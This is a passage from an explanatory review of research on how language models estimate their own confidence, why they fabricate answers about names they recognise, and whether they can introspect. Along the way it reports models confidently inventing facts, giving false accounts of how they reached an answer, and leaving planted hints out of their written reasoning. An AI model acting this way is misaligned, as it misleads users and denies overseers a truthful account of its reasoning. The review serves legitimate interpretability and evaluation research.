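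When models were trained and tested on arithmetic, their confidence instead correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The researchers attribute this to how similar the training and test questions were. The held-out category was multiplication by a single digit, and training had included both harder multiplication and single-digit addition. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic or medical questions, their confidence correlated more with consistency. For models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence correlated more with consistency on every test set, including the held-out topics of their own dataset.

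The same pattern appeared among individual questions. Yax and colleagues measured how close in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. Confidence tended to be closer to accuracy on nearby questions and closer to consistency on distant ones, though the relationship was moderate (a correlation of 0.49). The models learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned the accuracy of individual academic and medical training questions later, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics.

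### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe these as two kinds of self-knowledge. Confidence that follows consistency resembles first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state that is available for any question. Confidence that follows accuracy resembles third-person knowledge, because the model learns from its record which topics it handles well or badly, as an outside observer could. That record is of little use for unfamiliar topics.

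The probe's original position at the end of the network, where the probabilities of the options are easy to read, cannot explain the link between confidence and consistency. When the researchers retrained all the models with the probe halfway through, the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on academic and medical questions confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency almost disappeared.

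The control does not establish that the probe detects the model's leaning towards one option, because the probe could instead learn which kinds of question usually lead a model to commit to an answer. An outside observer could learn that too. Consistency and correctness also overlap heavily, since a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. The clearest evidence comes from questions the model consistently answers wrongly, where the two differ.

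The experiment covers only small models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning. On an open-ended question, a model can invent a name or date that no list of options would contain. The training also left the modified networks unable to answer questions, so they predicted the accuracy of their unmodified versions.

Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency may be the best signal available to any system without direct access to the truth, and they cite Caziot and Mamassian's similar finding about human perception. If a model learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, both might produce the same internal state. On this view, a model's internal state cannot reveal some of its errors.

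### Confident, consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors on open-ended questions about trivia and science. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

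The researchers then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
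| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all agreed, so hardly any correct answer could have lower entropy. Probes were worse at detecting these self-consistent errors than other errors, but they stayed well above chance, even when trained on a different dataset. Activations evidently contain some information about correctness that repeated sampling doesn't show, which counts against the strongest version of Yax and colleagues' suggestion. However, these probes read the activations after the model had answered, whereas Yax and colleagues' probes had only the question and its options.

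Models often don't share the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave one model's answers to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on its own activations scored 0.825, compared with 0.874 for a probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and 0.813 for one on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Probing the model that gave the answer therefore offered little advantage here.

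Writing out reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Each answered every problem eight times in both modes. Althoubi measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem were identical. If three of a model's four wrong answers were the same, this probability would be 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs match.

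Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. On a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger. When Althoubi compared only problems that produced at least two errors both with and without reasoning, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, so the increase did not occur merely because reasoning left only the hardest problems unsolved.

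Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. An answer that a reasoning model repeats every time may therefore still be reliable, but disagreement among its answers will reveal fewer of its remaining mistakes. Users also can't assume that a confidence signal means the same thing with reasoning on as with it off. In the smaller model, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

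### The stated confidence of frontier models

The most capable commercial models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their performance. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them 200 private questions with four options each. Three groups of questions tested spatial reasoning, calculation, and memory for exact words in well-known books. A fourth asked for facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

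Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and almost all its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%.

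These Brier scores reflect how much a model knows as well as how well calibrated it is. A model that knew nothing and always stated 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but still score 0.1875. Scores above that are a clearer sign of a problem, because a model could have avoided them by stating 25% every time. On the unknowable questions, the better models did state about 25%, and were right more often than that. They seem to recognise readily that they don't know these answers, perhaps because the question itself shows that the answer can't be known.

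The pattern was different when models answered from documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models from six companies answer 41 financial questions, three times each, from a folder of files. When the folder held only the relevant files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence every time, averaging 98.5%, and was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so GPT-5.6-sol was probably less overconfident than it appears here.

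The gap was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved 9.

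The estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. The way the model chose the problems may also exaggerate its overconfidence. A model that picks problems it expects to solve will tend to include those whose difficulty it has most underestimated, so its estimates might be less inflated for problems someone else chose.

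A model's stated confidence can be judged by how well it matches the model's accuracy or by how well it matches the model's internal uncertainty. Liu and colleagues review work on the second standard, called "faithful calibration", and report that frontier models largely fail to meet it too. The two standards can conflict. A model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia on every attempt, and states 99% confidence, may be reporting its internal state faithfully. Making its stated confidence more faithful would not warn the user, because its internal uncertainty is as low for Sydney as it would be for Canberra.

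## How recognising a name decides whether a model answers

The consistency of a model's answers affects its confidence, but whether it attempts an answer often depends on whether it recognises the name in the question. Researchers found this by tracing such decisions inside several models. In people, a familiar question strengthens the feeling of knowing the answer, even when they don't know it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy looks like a similar mistake.

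### Features for known and unknown names

A model's hidden activations are hard to interpret because each number in them plays a part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of directions, but training pushes nearly all of their strengths to zero for any one activation. Each direction then tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers call these directions features, and work out what each one represents by reading the text that activates it. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature to the model's activations. If the output changes, the feature can influence the model's behaviour,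 which a probe alone cannot show.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the models supply facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

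They then scored every feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones, for example, would score 0.85 as a detector of unknown names. To find detectors that worked for all four types of name, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the types. The best were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on two made-up names, "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

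Steering these features changed whether the model answered. The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already declined to answer some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them, and could make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

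The added vectors were about twice the size of the activations, so the experiments show what these directions can do but don't measure their usual influence. The effect was also uneven across steering strengths. When asked for the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst, the unmodified model answered Berlin. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, but at 500 it began describing a professional soccer player.

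The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, the version before post-training, yet those features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably used a distinction already present in the base model, which would mean developers don't have to create it.

The features may also affect whether the model retrieves a fact. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, copy facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The researchers compared this feature's effect on attention across the later heads with the effects of ten random features. The "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more in nine of the ten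 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and in all ten for Llama 3.1 8B, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B.

### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers use attribution graphs to study what activates a feature and what else it affects, which steering that feature does not reveal. Each graph is a partial map of these connections for a single prompt. To make one, researchers train a "replacement model" that approximates part of the original model's computation using features that are easier to interpret. They trace which features strengthen or weaken others in producing a particular output word, then remove the connections that contribute little. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

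Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement model with 30 million features. When the prompt asked which sport the fictitious Michael Batkin plays, the word "sport" activated features that pushed the model towards naming one, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features pushed it towards an apology. This group received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthened the "can't answer" features.

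In the graph for Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, overriding this default, and the model answered "Basketball".

The two questions about academic papers are a closer comparison, because they differ only in the name. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher who worked on the study itself, the model said it had no reliable information. None of the "known answer" features was active. When it gave its false answer about Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in all four cases:

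| Question | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Strengthen "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
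| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Strengthen "known answer" features | A fabricated answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | The wrong paper | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually, a refusal |

The Karpathy result is the most informative because the model fabricated its answer without any interference. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have suppressed the refusal the model would otherwise have given. This is only one example, so it cannot show how many fabrications arise this way.

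Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, which the simplest version of the account would not predict. The other interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers believe they found only part of the mechanism. Overall, their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones.

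A model can also say "I don't know" when it does know. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) gives a preliminary example. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It said that it didn't know, but without the role it correctly answered 3√3. The graph indicated that features for speaking as a child strengthened the "I don't know" response, as did a feature for hard problems. The hard-problem feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered while still in the role. The pathway to a refusal therefore depends on what the character in the prompt would be expected to know, as well as on what the model knows.

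### Other models, newer and older

Later work has reproduced the effect of familiarity on refusal in at least one newer model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Google's Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka then steered the model along the difference between its average activations for famous names and for all the others.

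| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Refusals after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 100% (towards "unfamiliar") |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | 0% (towards "familiar") |

When steered towards familiarity, the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Steering it in random directions by the same amount never produced a refusal and usually produced nonsense. But Brzezinka built the familiarity direction from the same athletes used to test it, and steered the model throughout its reply. The experiment does not show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction.

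Gemma-4-12B's refusals also depended on the kind of question. On a separate set of names, it declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. This looks like a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to any check on whether the name is familiar.

Three other models in the study, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each. Probes on their activations still separated real names from invented ones, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.93. Spelling may account for some of this, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. These models seem to have a usable familiarity signal that has no effect on whether they answer.

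Refusal isn't the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined an obscure question about earlier events, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. Kazei found a feature for the opening words of refusals, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff", but none for fabrication. On this evidence, Qwen3-1.7B answers unless something in the question, such as a recent date, prompts a refusal.

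Kazei steered the model towards refusal just before it began to answer questions it normally got wrong. At a strength slightly below the size of the activation, 97% of the replies opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening word, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. When Kazei steered the model away from refusal on questions it had refused, it mostly gave wrong answers, so it had rarely refused questions it could have answered correctly.

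Kazei suggests that post-training determines which response is the default, and groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma 2 because it declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. But that rate alone doesn't show which default Llama has, because a model that answers by default could also decline this often if it detected recent dates reliably.

Models may handle unanswerable questions differently when the questions don't depend on an unfamiliar name. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used questions that have no definite answer and questions about documents that leave out the necessary information. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it compared the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of an abstention. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from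 unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. In Claude's circuit, by contrast, the tendency to decline is there from the start, and recognising the name suppresses it.

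### Recognising a name without having the fact

Ferrando and colleagues' experiments could not separate recognising a name from knowing facts about it. The researchers classed a name as known or unknown by whether the model got facts about it right, so a name that the model recognised but had no correct facts about would have counted as unknown. Their "known" feature might therefore detect recognition, available facts or both.

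A second study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), measured the two separately in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Probes read the activations after the question and before any answer. The models then described each of 42 famous athletes in one sentence, five times. A model counted as correct on an athlete only if another model judged all five answers right.

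| Parameters | Famous or invented athlete (AUROC of probe) | Correct of 42, strict judging | Correct of 42, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model's activations distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model rarely described the famous ones without error. It typically identified the athlete correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict judging somewhat understated the models' accuracy because it also failed some answers that a length limit had cut short. The gap between recognising athletes and describing them accurately remained under lenient judging, which didn't penalise answers for being cut short.

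Telling famous athletes from invented ones is an easy test, so the probes can't show whether familiarity also increases with model size. A detector that works this well on names still doesn't show whether the details in an answer are right. When Brzezinka looked for signals that separated right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, the results were inconsistent across models.

Other activations may carry some information about whether the model will answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals, then looked for features in the older Gemma 2B chat model that separated questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73 on films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something was unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. It was different from the features for recognising names,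 and a weaker signal.

A model can recognise a name well enough to attempt an answer without knowing enough to answer correctly. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of fabrication, compared invented artworks and research papers with real but obscure ones. Its hypothesis is that invented items usually leave no consistent trace in training data, while obscure ones often leave some. If so, models might be more likely to fabricate answers about obscure names. Gemma-4-12B did not fit that prediction. It declined 81% of questions about obscure athletes and 64% about invented ones, though with 42 names in each group the difference could be due to chance.

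Recognition also can't explain which false answer a model gives. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes these errors to specific associations, such as a scientist's link to a field or an award, that override what the question asks. The study tested models with questions about scientists, each of which had a correct candidate and a wrong one. A preference for famous names would have produced more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, but models made fewer. In one setting of a Claude model, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The paper Claude attributed to Karpathy is one of the best known in its field, but it is also closely associated with deep learning, as he is, so it was a plausible choice once the model had begun to answer.

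### How far this resembles the feeling of knowing

The familiarity account of human judgment predicts errors like the Karpathy one, which resembles the false sense of knowing that Reder and Ritter's participants got from practised numbers. In both cases, familiarity is usually a helpful cue, and it misleads mainly when the person or model recognises the subject of a question but hasn't learned the answer.

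The evidence for people is stronger in one important way, because Schwartz and Metcalfe varied familiarity itself. They made some words more familiar without improving memory for the answers, and the feeling of knowing still rose. Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's "known answer" features directly, which shows that these features can affect the reply but not what normally activates them. The features might respond to how often a name appeared in training, or to how many facts the model associates with it. Someone could test this by training a model on text that repeats a new name many times without giving any facts about the person, and then asking the model for such a fact.

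People can also revise an early feeling of knowing if they search their memory and find nothing useful. The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku cover only the start of replies that it gave without reasoning first, so they can't show whether a model would make a similar correction. A model that reasons before answering has more chance to notice that it lacks the fact, but *HalluHard* found that the effect of reasoning on abstention varied between models.

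## Whether a confidence signal counts as self-monitoring

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to unfamiliar names and can make it decline a question, as a good monitor of its knowledge would. But Jack Lindsey, who led the study that found these features, notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) that recognising a name seems to happen separately from retrieving facts about it, so a model can judge whether it knows something without examining its own activations. Researchers disagree about what else a model must do for such a signal to count as self-monitoring.

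### Convincing explanations that are false

A model's own account of how it reached an answer can't settle whether a confidence signal counts as self-monitoring, because people and models both give confident explanations that are false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described experiments in which people gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people find such reasons by considering what would plausibly explain a choice like theirs, which an outsider could do equally well.

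In the study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method. Some features estimated the rough size of the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. The model's explanation matches the way schoolbooks teach addition, and the model presumably learned that description from text, separately from learning to add.

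Models also leave out real causes when they explain their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models used hints researchers had planted in the prompts, but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

### The argument for two conditions

Even a true self-report may not come from looking inward. A model can correctly say that it is a language model because its developers trained it to say so. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, build an argument on this gap between accurate reports and introspection:

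1. In the strong sense, a system introspects only if it inspects its own internal states, in addition to using them for a task.
2. This requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states and could not be produced from the input alone.
3. It also requires a second-order representation, an internal state that is about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".
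4. A report can be accurate without privileged access, because the model may infer it from the input.
5. A report can be accurate and depend on privileged access without any second-order representation, because an ordinary internal state may trigger the right words directly.
6. Accurate reports therefore do not show that a model introspects in the strong sense.

Models' reports of their own temperature are a clear example of step 4. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. One study found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes later work showing that such reports follow the style of the text. Whatever the real setting, a model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A second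 model could guess the temperature equally well from the same text.

Sentiment classification shows why using internal states isn't enough for self-monitoring. A model that labels a film review as positive relies on its internal representation of the review's tone, but we wouldn't call this introspection, because the label is about the review. Describing the label as a report on the model's activations wouldn't change how the model produces it.

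For step 5, Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. If tampering makes activations larger, the rule will be reliable. It also has privileged access, since the prompt does not reveal the tampering. But the rule does not need to represent the activation as an activation. They compare such mechanisms to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes but does not need to represent temperature.

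The requirement for second-order representation is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for one state to be about another, and Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for it. One could also call the threshold rule a primitive monitor, because it passes information about the system's state to something that reports on that state, which is close to how Nelson and Narens define monitoring.

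Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would make a second-order representation more plausible. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes should use it as information about the model, for example to hedge an answer. It should also track the abnormality itself when the usual cue, such as a large activation, is missing or misleading. The Karpathy error suggests that Claude's features for known names do not meet this last condition.

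### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Singh and colleagues then applied their conditions to published experiments. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. They recorded a model's activations as it read sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on how far the model's activations for that sentence pointed in a chosen direction. After seeing a list of labelled sentences, the model could often predict the label of a new one. Li, Xiong and colleagues concluded that the model could monitor its activations.

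Some of the directions came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical conduct, so a model could predict the labels by judging the conduct. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction that a model with access to its activations could in principle read. But accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

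Other labels came from the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model processes them in context. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The shuffling test is the weaker of the two. Li and colleagues had already found that models can monitor only a limited range of directions, so a model might well fail on an arbitrary one. They compare this limit to neurofeedback, in which some patterns of brain activity are easier to learn than others. The input classifiers are harder to answer because they show that a model could get the same results without monitoring its activations, though they do not prove that models do this.

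In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to make the labels harder to infer from the text. They gave models false claims, such as that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, a car made by Nissan. From the activations, they measured how strongly the model represented the true and false answers, and sorted each measure into three levels. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted the level correctly 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifiers used only the embeddings of two names, such as Infiniti QX and Fiat, and scored 50% to 57%. The names therefore contain enough information to explain the models' success, but the comparison doesn't show that the models relied on them, because the classifiers had 450 training examples and the models had 30.

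Li and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. But they had asked models to write sentences matching a label, which a model can do by writing about kind or unkind acts. Aoki and colleagues ruled this out by requiring the same sentence on every turn. After each of 50 turns, the model received a score computed from its activations, with no explanation of how to raise it. If the model could control its activations, reversing the scoring should have moved them in the opposite direction. In four open-weight models, any such effects were small and inconsistent. In one typical set of results, activations drifted the same way even when the scores were random.

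### Detecting injected concepts

The best-known positive evidence comes from Lindsey's 2025 experiments, in which the model could not infer the answer from the prompt. To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, sometimes added the vector, and asked whether the model detected anything.

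Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the best layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, these replies separate injected trials from the others with an AUROC of 0.60. The AUROC for detection alone may be higher, since a success also required naming the right concept. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Injections also did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered no.

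The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Base models showed no net ability to detect injections.

Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must not pass through text the model has already produced, and the model must represent the state internally as its own. He acknowledged that he had not directly shown that the model met the last condition, and suggested that it might only be detecting that its activations were abnormal for the context. His interpretation is therefore closer to Singh and colleagues' than his paper's title suggests.

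Singh and colleagues tested the idea that models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not tamper with its activations. A model that could detect such tampering should not confuse it with a prompt like this. The table gives results for two of the models. Gemma could report only an injection or nothing, while Llama could also report that someone had manipulated the prompt.

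| Model | What the researchers did | Model reported nothing | Model reported an injection | Model reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Nothing | 100% | 0% | Not offered |
| Gemma 3 27B | Injected a concept | 86.9% | 10.9% | Not offered |
| Gemma 3 27B | Manipulated the prompt | 51.5% | 48.5% | Not offered |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
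| Llama 3.1 70B | Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Gemma reported injections over four times as often when the researchers had only changed the prompt. Llama was almost equally likely to call a real injection an injection or a manipulated prompt. But it reported injections more often when they were real (40.2%) than when the prompt had been manipulated (17.3%), so it may have had some ability to tell them apart. With differently worded instructions, however, it scored near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often.

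These results may not apply to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test. They also injected concepts very early in the network, because that gave the best detection. In the main experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, the best layer was the second of 80, while Lindsey's best layer was about two-thirds of the way through Claude. A change so close to the input may be harder to distinguish from a change in the prompt.

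Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7% at their best layers. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

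The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in a later layer. They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and later guess the content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice a change in their thinking and make up an explanation for it.

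Even the detection was not entirely specific. At one setting that gave good detection, Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where Qwen was clearly more likely to report an injection in itself. Their experiments and those of Singh and colleagues largely agree on what the models can do, but Lederman and Mahowald call the result introspection, whereas Singh and colleagues would want evidence of more than sensitivity to irregularity.

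### Predicting one's own answers

Another way to test for privileged access is to compare a model with a well-informed outsider. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character it would write. The model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's record of behaviour. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. But Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the models failed on more complex tasks.

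A model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reporting its second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, since an outsider could not recover the answer from the prompt. But this method needs no second-order representation, because the model only has to answer the question and report part of that answer.

A model may also predict itself best because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open-weight models. They took pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, recorded the probability each model assigned to each sentence, and asked the model which sentence was better. They then measured how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model. Some of the models differed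 only in the random numbers used to start their training.

Models predicted similar models better, but had no additional advantage in predicting themselves. The correlations between answers and probabilities were never above 0.25. Song and colleagues also found no self-prediction advantage when models chose the next word, including in nonsense text with no right choice. These models were not trained to predict themselves, so the results do not rule out the ability that Binder and colleagues produced by training.

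The same objection applies to evidence about confidence. Kadavath and colleagues' models were slightly better at predicting their own success, but the comparison didn't include near-copies of those models. Tan and colleagues' probes worked about as well on a second model's activations, so outsiders can get much of the information about whether an answer is right.

Random preferences are harder for an outsider to guess. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose products for 100 fictional people, in what Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result. Each person's choices followed randomly chosen weights for features such as price, but the training text never gave the weights. When asked about the weights in a separate conversation, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. It could not have guessed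 them from common sense or read them off its earlier choices. But it may have stored a fact about each person's preferences during training and recalled it, without monitoring the decision itself.

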